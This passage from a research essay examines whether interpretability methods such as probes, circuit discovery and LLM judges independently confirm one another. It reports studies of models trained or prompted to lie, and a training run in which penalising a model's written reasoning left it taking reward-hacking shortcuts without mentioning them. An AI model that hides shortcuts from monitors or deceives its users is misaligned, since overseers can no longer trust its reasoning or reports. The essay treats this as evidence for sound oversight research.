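The contrast between belief and acceptance suggests that evidence from different levels of analysis needs to be combined. Suppose the evidence in a prompt makes it 95% probable that a bridge can carry a lorry. A model says in a quiz that the bridge is safe, but advises a driver about to cross it to find another route. This looks like acceptance, because the response changes with the stakes. But someone who was steadily 95% confident would do the same, since a 5% chance of collapse matters little in a quiz and a great deal on the bridge. The advice depends on both the model's confidence and the stakes, so behaviour alone may not separate their effects.

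A reliable internal measure of the model's confidence could help, if researchers had one. They would vary the stakes, as Friedman and Duede recommend, and take a reading each time. If the model believes the bridge is safe, the reading should stay about the same while the advice changes, but if it merely accepts that the bridge is safe, the reading should change with the stakes. The linking claim is that the reading reflects how probable the model takes the statement to be, and not just what it is about to say. Researchers could test this claim by checking whether the reading still follows the evidence when the evidence changes but the advice does not.

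## Whether interpretability methods confirm one another

A researcher who wants to compare a model's behaviour with its internal activity first needs an internal finding she can trust. She can check it with a second internal method. The main methods do different things to a model, but several depend on the same assumptions, so they could agree on a false result.

### Five tools and their assumptions

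Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a large group of artificial neurons that processes each token separately. The activity at any stage is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers.

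To train a probe, researchers record a model's activity on examples that have some property and examples that lack it, such as true and false sentences. They then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. Even if the classifier succeeds, the model may not use the property, because activity can carry information that has no effect on the answers.

Activation patching changes a model's activity as well as reading it. A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers run the prompt again with the names altered so that the right answer is different, then copy the activity of one attention head from the second run into the first. If "Mary" becomes less likely, the head probably matters to the answer. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that this conclusion depends on the patch not switching on a normally dormant parallel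 pathway. They cite an experiment in which the behaviour changed as expected when researchers patched the direction thought to carry a feature, but also when they activated a direction at right angles to it.

Steering adds a direction to the model's activity. Researchers often find the direction for a property, such as politeness, by subtracting the average activity on contrasting prompts from the average on polite ones. They assume that the model stores the property as a direction, and that pushing the activity along it produces only states the model would reach without steering.

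A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a large set of features, with only a few active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, and assume that the features are the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite evidence against this assumption. About a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This alone may be weak evidence, since a smaller autoencoder has room for fewer features, but some of the larger one's features were also combinations of the smaller one's.

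Circuit discovery looks for a small part of the model that can produce a behaviour without the rest. Researchers score each component or connection, keep the highest-scoring ones and replace the activity of the others with a stand-in for normal activity, such as zero or an average over many prompts. Patching every connection separately would take too long, so they usually estimate its effect:

effect ≈ (activity on altered prompt − activity on original prompt) × (rate at which the answer changes with that activity)

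These methods assume that a small part of the model produces most of the behaviour and that the stand-in is neutral. The choice of stand-in can greatly affect the result. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, part of a website that rates published claims about circuits, the best-known circuit for the task with Mary and John scored 87% for reproducing the full model's behaviour when researchers used averages as the stand-in, but below 50% with other stand-ins.

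| Method | Treats properties as directions | Uses contrasting prompts | Needs a stand-in for normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (linear) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activation patching | Only when patching a direction | Yes | Yes |
| Steering | Yes | Usually | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | No | Only when deleting features |
| Circuit discovery | Only when the parts are features | Yes | Yes |
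| Reading the weights | Sometimes | No | No |

A probe and a steering direction made from the same prompts can agree because both picked up the same unintended feature. If the polite prompts are also longer, for example, both may pick up length. Activation patching and circuit discovery have so much in common that their agreement is close to replication. The method in the last row is different because it examines the weights, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind. Researchers can sometimes use them to work out what a component would do, without running any prompts.

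### One circuit, 15,840 settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that circuit discovery often gives conflicting answers when only its settings change, although methods that share so many assumptions should at least give similar answers. The study used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file compatible accounts.

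Every setting came from published work. Mahale combined six ways of scoring connections, 22 ways of replacing the activity of those left out, four measures of how well a circuit works, three thresholds, two wordings of the prompts and five random samples of them. This makes 15,840 combinations. (A seventh way of scoring connections crashed every time.)

Only 7,561 combinations found a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers the behaviour mainly depends on and how widely it is distributed. The most common claim, with 41% of the total, was that the behaviour depends on a widely distributed set of components, mainly in the early layers. The next, with 28%, was that it depends on a sparse set, mainly in the late layers. If n_c combinations lead to claim c, and N is the total number of combinations, two combinations chosen at random lead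 to different claims with probability

1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

This came to 73.2%. With nine different claims, it could not have been much above 89%.

The circuits also had little in common. Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either of them. The median overlap was 4%. But the circuits ranged in size from 10 connections to 10,000, which limits how much they can overlap. About 18% of the pairs combine a circuit of 10 with one of 10,000, and their overlap can be at most 0.1%, even if the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one.

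| Pairs compared | Different claims |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2% |
| Circuits chosen with the same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

At a fixed size, the discovered circuits were more stable on average than random ones, so the method does find something. But that average combines two very different groups, since about nine-tenths of the same-size pairs are between circuits of 10 connections or between circuits of 10,000. The largest circuits all led to the same claim, but so did random circuits of that size, which touch every part of the model. Among the smallest circuits, 45% of pairs led to different claims, compared with 73% for random circuits.

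The smallest circuits also barely performed the task, getting about 51% of the examples right, roughly what guessing between two names would achieve. A careful analyst might refuse to report such a circuit, so the headline figure is less worrying than it looks. But at every size, pairs of circuits agreed hardly more than chance would predict on which examples they got right, so the instability isn't just one mechanism being described in different ways.

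Mahale's results cover one model, one task and one family of methods. They are a good reason to distrust a circuit found with a single combination of settings. They don't show whether circuit discovery would agree with a probe or with a reading of the weights, because Mahale did not compare these methods. Mahale also recounts a disagreement between published studies, described in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about one behaviour and a third found both partly correct.

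### Several explanations of one network

Analysts might disagree because there is no single explanation to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR function, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and give 1 if it finds either.

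Researchers usually search for an explanation of a network in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. They first looked for parts of the network that reproduced its answers when the rest was removed. Many different parts did so without error, and several interpretations of what the neurons computed fitted each part equally well.

They also started from candidate algorithms and searched the network for each one. To test a match, they changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

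Because these explanations all pass perfectly, the tests give no reason to prefer one to another. The network might also compute the answer in two ways at once, and then both explanations would be right but incomplete. For larger networks that do harder tasks, fewer or more explanations may pass, and nobody can list all the candidates to find out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept explanations that let them predict and control the network. If they want a unique explanation, they will need stricter tests, or several tests that complement one another.

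A test can also produce a false positive by finding an algorithm in an untrained network, which has only random weights. According to Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) obtained near-perfect scores on randomly initialised models with the same kind of matching test. They had allowed the mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activity to be as complicated as necessary, so the mapping itself could do the computation.

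Allowing only simple linear mappings makes a high score more informative. Even then, researchers can run the same test on an untrained copy of the network, since a score of 95% means much less if the untrained copy scores 90%. This checks for a different fault from Mahale's random circuits, which came from the trained model and show how stable a claim would be if an analyst picked connections at random.

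### Circuits for different tasks

Circuits for different tasks should differ, just as tests of different abilities should not correlate too highly. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They extracted the circuits once with a method that averages the estimated effect over several steps between the altered prompt and the original, and once with a method that traces the answer's score backwards through the layers.

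| Circuits compared (attention heads and MLP blocks) | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 0.23 |
| Different tasks, same method | 0.56 |

This fails Campbell and Fiske's third condition, because we can infer more about a circuit's contents from the method that produced it than from the task it is for. The 0.56 figure is for the averaging method, but circuits from the other method also overlapped substantially across tasks.

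Li and Subramani then disabled each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy. With the averaging method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Disabling an equally large random set of parts usually did less damage, so the circuits were not random. They seem to include parts that a model needs for almost everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

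When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, the results were nearly the reverse. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered performance by about 29 points more than disabling another task's circuit. But the circuits changed from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features, which they tested in one model, were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

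Overlap between tasks may reflect a model reusing the same parts for many purposes, rather than a defect of the method. Li and Subramani think such reuse could help the model to generalise. But overlap limits what agreement can show. If two methods both pick out an MLP block as important for addition, they may be right, but the block may be just as important for answering science questions. Addition was partly an exception. In Li and Subramani's comparison with circuits for other tasks, disabling the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

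### Induction heads

The strongest case for agreement between internal methods concerns how models repeat patterns from earlier in a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argue that two attention heads do this together. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", and the model has just read "Mrs" again. When the model read "Dursley", a previous-token head recorded that "Mrs" came before it. An induction head now uses that record to find "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

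Olsson and colleagues supported this account with four kinds of evidence:

- *Attention patterns.* They gave models random sequences of tokens and then repeated them. Certain heads attended to the token that had come next the first time. The model cannot have memorised these sequences, because they were random.
- *Weights.* In small models without MLP blocks, they could read from the weights that these heads would match and copy tokens.
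- *Training dynamics.* Induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, models suddenly improved at using earlier text to predict later text. Before it, they typically gave the correct token at most 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Afterwards they gave it about 1.5 times as much.
- *Ablation.* When they removed the induction heads from small models without MLP blocks, almost all of this advantage disappeared.

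They also changed how attention works so that a single layer could do what normally takes two. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads and gain little from earlier text, but one-layer models with this change did gain from it.

Each kind of evidence could mislead in a different way. A head might attend to the right token without affecting the answer, and weights might encode an ability the model never uses. Something else might have formed at the same point in training, and removing a head might damage an unrelated process. It is hard to think of one fault that would produce all four results. The evidence also links the two levels of analysis, because improved prediction is a fact about the model's behaviour.

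All four kinds of evidence are available only for the smallest models:

| Evidence | Small, without MLP blocks | Small, with MLP blocks | Large (up to 13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ablation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading the weights | Yes | No | No |

Olsson and colleagues say their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is correlational for large models, and suggest that other pairs of cooperating heads may form at the same time. Their models also had a good deal in common. Apart from a check in which they trained small models on a different dataset, all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

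The name "induction head" can make the evidence look more uniform than it is. The LessWrong forum post *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that researchers use one definition based on a head's mechanism, which applies to toy models, and another based on what a head does with repeated text. Many readers wrongly conclude that someone has worked out the mechanism in large models. Heads that behave alike may work differently, since Olsson and colleagues found signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2 that relies on token positions.

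In later experiments, researchers disabled the heads that copy exact tokens in Llama-2-7b, and the model began to paraphrase text it would otherwise have copied (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*). Other heads apparently carry a word's meaning instead of its exact form, and the two kinds work in parallel. The claim that certain heads copy repeated text is therefore much better supported than the claim that they explain most of what large models learn from their prompts.

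### The "triangulated" standard

Mechanistic Validity calls a claim "triangulated" when several methods with different assumptions support the same mechanism, and it puts induction heads in this category. Its *Verdict Tier 4* asks researchers to name at least two methods, state what each assumes, measure how far the resulting circuits overlap, and identify the parts that every method finds. They should also make at least three predictions that can be tested separately, and different methods should confirm at least two of them. Repeating activation patching with new settings counts only as replication.

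This list is sensible and would exclude many published circuits. But the website names no authors, and its pages apply the standard inconsistently. The page that defines "triangulated" gives the core of the circuit for the Mary and John task as an example, while the website's case studies rate the whole circuit only "causally suggestive". That page also places "triangulated" above "mechanistically supported", but Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* reverses the order. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* gives induction heads an overall rating that does not reflect how much weaker the evidence is for large models.

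The standard also relies heavily on the parts that every method finds, but Li and Subramani's results suggest that the model may need some of these for every task. Researchers should therefore check that the shared parts differ from those they find for an unrelated task. The standard may also be too strict in requiring that methods have no failure modes in common, since a second method is useful if it can rule out even one serious rival explanation.

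Researchers cannot judge independence unless papers state their assumptions, whatever standard they choose. Lin and Liu examined ten papers on interpretability and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately and one person did the coding, so this doesn't show how common the omission is. *Certified Circuits* presents a method that repeatedly samples the data and guarantees that a circuit is stable under changes to the data, but a stable circuit can still be wrong if every sample shares the same flaw.

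### The same circuit in several models

Researchers often treat a mechanism as better established once they have found it in several models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two models to have the same circuit. The position of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so the third head in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Trott suggests five ways in which circuits can correspond:

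1. They perform the same function.
2. They form at a similar stage of training.
3. They occupy similar layers.
4. They connect to other parts in similar ways.
5. They have a similar geometry, for example in the space of weights.

Trott tested the second and third on heads that attend to the previous token. Trott used four sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size that started from different random weights. In all of them, these heads began to form after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every model explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the heads attended to the previous token. The heads' positions were much less consistent, even between versions of the same size. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether they affected the models' predictions.

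The nine versions rule out the explanation that the heads are an accident of one set of starting weights, but the heads could still be an effect of the training text or the architecture, which all the models share. This hardly matters for a claim about Pythia models alone. For a claim about language models in general, 36 Pythia models are much weaker evidence than 36 models from different developers with different data would be. Trott adds that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like, since developers release models for their own research or commercial reasons.

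Testing more models with the same method does not correct a fault in the method. If attention heads can attend to the previous token without using the information there, researchers who study only attention patterns could make the same mistake in every model. Agreement between models shows how widely a finding holds, but researchers need agreement between methods to know whether it is right.

Agreement between models is better evidence when the models have less in common. GPT-J seems to add numbers using dials, a method that resembles the one researchers had earlier found in a tiny transformer trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. GPT-J is far larger and learned from ordinary text, so shared training data is unlikely to explain the resemblance. But the researchers who studied GPT-J may have been looking for dials, which makes their finding somewhat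 less surprising.

### One explanation for different behaviours

Consilience in Whewell's sense requires one explanation to cover a new kind of fact without adjustment, so agreement between methods or models is not enough. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025), who use philosophy of science to evaluate explanations in interpretability, similarly recommend that researchers look for unifying explanations.

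Induction heads may be an example. Olsson and colleagues defined them by how they copy random tokens, then looked at what some of them did with ordinary text in a 13-billion-parameter model. One helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the other language. Another worked on lines that paired words by category, such as a month and an animal. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same kind, even when a line of another kind shared one of the words.

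To cover these cases, the explanation has to change from "find the same token" to "find a similar token". Although this is an adjustment, Fisch counts stretching a concept in this way as genuine consilience. The evidence is limited, however, because Olsson and colleagues chose a few striking heads and could not work out from the weights how those heads recognise similar tokens.

Shared components are not enough for consilience. Li and Subramani mention an earlier finding that GPT-2 Medium uses much the same circuit to name the right person and to give the colour of an object. The two circuits share 78% of their attention heads. The researchers who found this took it as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm, but the same heads might appear in both circuits because every task depends on them.

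A better test would use the explanation of what each head does with names to predict which mistakes the model will make about colours when that head is disabled. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a similar test for new models, in which researchers register a prediction before generating the test data. Registering predictions about a new behaviour as well would come close to Whewell's test, because nobody could adjust the explanation after seeing the results.

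## Errors that internal and behavioural studies can share

Mechanistic Validity's *Behavioral Evidence* gives the usual reason for combining studies of a model's behaviour with studies of its internal activity, which is that behaviour alone can't show how a model works. Both kinds of study often use the same labelled examples, prompts and language model as a judge, and a fault in any of these can mislead both. Agreement between them can therefore be weaker evidence than it would be if they went wrong in different ways, as researchers often assume they do.

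### Labels that fit more than one property

A truth probe is a probe trained on statements people have labelled true or false. Researchers hope to use these probes to detect when a model says something it internally represents as false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained truth probes on the model LLaMA 30b, using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. They tested the probes on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training data. Probes from three layers were right 81% to 83% of the time. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to only 53% to 60%.

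The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". These are hard to rule out because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and most people believe most of those. Suppose a probe detects what is widely believed instead of what is true. A behavioural test with the same statements would count a model as truthful if it repeated what most people believe. The probe and the test would agree, but neither would show that the model distinguishes truth from popular opinion.

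Doing without labels creates a different problem. One method gives the probe pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If p is the probability of truth that the probe assigns, training minimises

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. But a probe can satisfy both terms perfectly by giving 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement with one. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this in two of the three layers they tried. In the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%.

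Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that the failure on negated statements came from the model rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in eight models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, success meant only doing better than chance. A probe for popular opinion would also pass this test, because when most people believe a statement, they don't believe its negation.

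Researchers can separate truth from opinion by using statements on which the two differ. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people believed in past eras was almost at right angles to a truth probe. This suggests that the truth probe does not detect belief in general, though it might still detect what people believe today.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how overlapping labels can mislead. In a game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could have learned either. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

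Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals every time. On rival trials, a truth probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so the truth could still be read from the model's internal activity. A probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on the same activity. A researcher who thought that the lies and this low score confirmed each other could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the truth. The true answer and the required answer are opposites on rival trials, so a score of 0.006 for truth is also a score of 0.994 for the required answer. The allies-only probe probably agreed with the model's behaviour because it was detecting the answer the model was about to give.

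The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a copy of the value in the prompt. Jayabahu therefore concludes only that the true value was still recoverable, not that the model believed or used it.

Both kinds of study can also look for the wrong property. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A fact-checker that looks for false statements in a model's answers and a truth probe that looks for signs of falsehood in its internal activity could both miss this kind of deception.

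### Judges that make the same mistakes

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers often use a language model to label them. They also use language models to score behaviour, such as how honest an answer is. Suppose one judge model does both and confuses hedging with honesty. It labels a feature "honesty" because the feature is active on text full of "perhaps" and "it seems". When researchers steer with that feature, the answers fill up with hedges, and the judge rates them as more honest. The internal and behavioural results agree because both depend on the same error.

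Using a different model for each job may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

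To see how much this matters, suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. The 60% figure comes from Kim and colleagues, and the other numbers are hypothetical.

| How the models err | Both right | Same wrong answer | Odds that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | 1.3% | 48 to 1 |
| They choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 64% | 2.4% | 27 to 1 |
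| They also both err on 15% of questions instead of 4% | 75% | 9% | 8 to 1 |

Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are with

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Nine models then judged other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct ones. A judge's scores correlated with its similarity to the model it was judging at 0.84 on average. Accurate models tend to be similar, which explains part of this, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's.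 On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges would. Nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if ρ is about 0.44. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge did better than a panel, because weaker, largely redundant judges could outvote it. Using a different kind of automated judge may not make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of judge called a decision model. The study was unable to identify the cause.

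Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known answers, separately for each model it scores. For qualities such as honesty, where no answers are known, people can rate a sample, as they did in Contreras's study of self-reports.

### Circular validation

Researchers can find a direction for refusal by comparing a model's activity when it refuses requests with its activity when it complies. Suppose they steer with this direction, see more refusals, and conclude that it represents harmfulness. Because they chose the direction for separating refusals from compliance, they should expect steering to produce refusals whether the direction represents harmfulness or just a tendency to begin with "Sorry". The likelihood ratio between these explanations is close to 1, so the agreement between the behavioural and internal results shows that the direction can influence the answers, but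 not what it represents.

Lin and Liu sum this up as "Validation is not identification". Of the ten interpretability papers they examined, five treated a successful test of this kind as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The other two were mainly about how such tests fail.

Validation of lie detectors can also be circular. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests whether probes can recover a model's beliefs while it plays a character who disagrees with them. It defines the model's belief as the answer it gives consistently across five samples as an ordinary assistant, and discards questions that the assistant gets wrong. This is a sensible way to test whether a probe can recover the assistant's usual answers during role-play. But a probe's agreement with these labels isn't independent evidence that the model believes those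 answers, because the labels came from them.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describes a similar problem in his own results. He tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they apparently believed. He verified these beliefs using the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. The only detector that remained strong was a language model that read the chain of thought, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Cooney notes that this was partly an artefact, because his verification favoured beliefs that a reader could find in the chain of thought. A model that lied without writing down its belief would probably have been excluded from the test.

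### The same artificial setting

The accuracy of Cooney's other three detectors, two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities, depended on how the models were made to lie. He first tested all four detectors on 31 models that he had prompted to lie, and they worked better on more capable models. But the accuracy of these three dropped sharply on the models trained to lie, so a laboratory that tested them only on prompted lies would have overestimated them.

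An internal study and a behavioural test can share an error if they use the same prompts. If a prompt gives the model a reason to lie, its answer may be false and a probe may correctly report a lie. The two results agree, but they reveal little about whether the model lies when nobody has prompted it to. If researchers find a circuit with one set of prompts and test its behaviour with very similar ones, both results may depend on something peculiar to those prompts. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a circuit that reproduces 95% of a model's preference between two names on 100 prompts, but might fail with other names or sentence structures. If a model recognises a test, its internal activity and its answers may both differ from those in ordinary use.

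### How a penalty can hide evidence

Training can also make a source of evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

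During training with a penalty that applied to the model's reasoning, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

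Someone who monitored only the model's wording would have thought the problem was shrinking. If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only slightly, from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. This estimate is rough because it treats signs of shortcuts as a count of them.

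Reasoning that did not mention a shortcut also became weaker evidence that the model had not taken one. Suppose a model that takes no shortcut never mentions taking one. At the start, such reasoning was about 9 times (1/0.112) as probable if the model had taken no shortcut as if it had. By the end, it was about 2.7 times (1/0.364) as probable.

Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same danger applies to any detector that developers use in training, including a probe. If they penalise a model both for bad answers and for setting off a probe, the answers may come to look good and the probe may stop giving warnings while the underlying problem remains. In this run, Google could detect the hidden shortcuts because the solutions still contained signs of them.

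### Errors that only one kind of study makes

Some errors affect only internal studies. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and steering can push the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. A study that only changes the prompt can't make either error.

Behavioural studies can't distinguish a model that adds from one that has memorised the sums. They also can't show that a model giving a false answer still carries the true one in its internal activity, as the model did in Jayabahu's game.

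A behavioural experiment can help a researcher test whether a model uses a property she has found with a probe, but it can't help her check the probe's labels if it uses the same ones.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

The strongest remedy is to use an internal finding to predict, before testing, how a model will behave in conditions where the competing explanations imply different results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation. An internal finding might mean that a model represents gender directly, or that it uses a person's profession as a proxy. Both interpretations are reproducible, so repeating the analysis can't decide between them, but they predict different behaviour on new data.

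Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made such predictions in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* for 270 small transformers they had trained to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to be properly nested, as in "(())". Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The new strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but were not properly nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so their accuracy on those could not show which rule they would apply to the new ones.

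Li and colleagues then looked at the models' attention on familiar strings. In some models, certain heads tracked the positions where the closing parentheses so far outnumbered the opening ones, which is a sign of bad nesting. Models with at least one such head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. One-layer models had no such heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

The heads were not always responsible for the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues disrupted them by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This made models with one type of nesting head worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, but it improved models with the other, much more common type, so those heads had been interfering with the rule. On familiar strings, the disruption reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so researchers who tested only those strings might have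 concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

A pattern can predict behaviour without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. But Li and colleagues learned what the pattern predicted by comparing hundreds of models trained on the same task. A developer with a single large model can't make that comparison, and the correlation might not hold for that model.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks. In one task, the model decided whether a price fell between two limits. Researchers already had an account of the steps the model uses on familiar prompts, such as checking whether the price is above the lower limit, and could locate where its activity represents each step. Huang and colleagues changed details that should not affect the answer,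 such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

The paper's best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the activity for one step from the new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the account of the task implies, the model has probably carried out that step correctly on the new prompt too. The paper compares this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the activity at the last token of the prompt. In the table, the name task is the one with Mary and John, and scores range from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect.

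| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar price questions, but it lost most of its advantage over chance when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings Huang and colleagues tried. It was weaker on general-knowledge questions, where researchers' account of the steps is very incomplete. The method also uses the answer the model has just given, so it predicts whether that answer is right, not what it will be.

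Predicting the behaviour of more capable models on harder problems may be much more difficult. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announced a contest on olympiad-level mathematics. Entrants are given a problem that a model has answered correctly, and must predict whether the model will also be right on most altered versions of it. The organisers keep the test problems secret so that nobody can adjust a method to fit them. In the organisers' own trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe may be hardly better than guessing.

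Predictions about honesty or deception are harder to score than predictions about mathematics. A program can check whether parentheses are nested or a sum is right, but researchers often rely on a language model to decide whether an answer was deceptive. If the same model also labelled the internal feature behind the prediction, it could make the same error in both steps, and the prediction could appear correct as a result. Researchers can reduce this risk by having people score the new behaviour without knowing what the internal finding predicted.

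## Four claims about AI models tested from inside and outside

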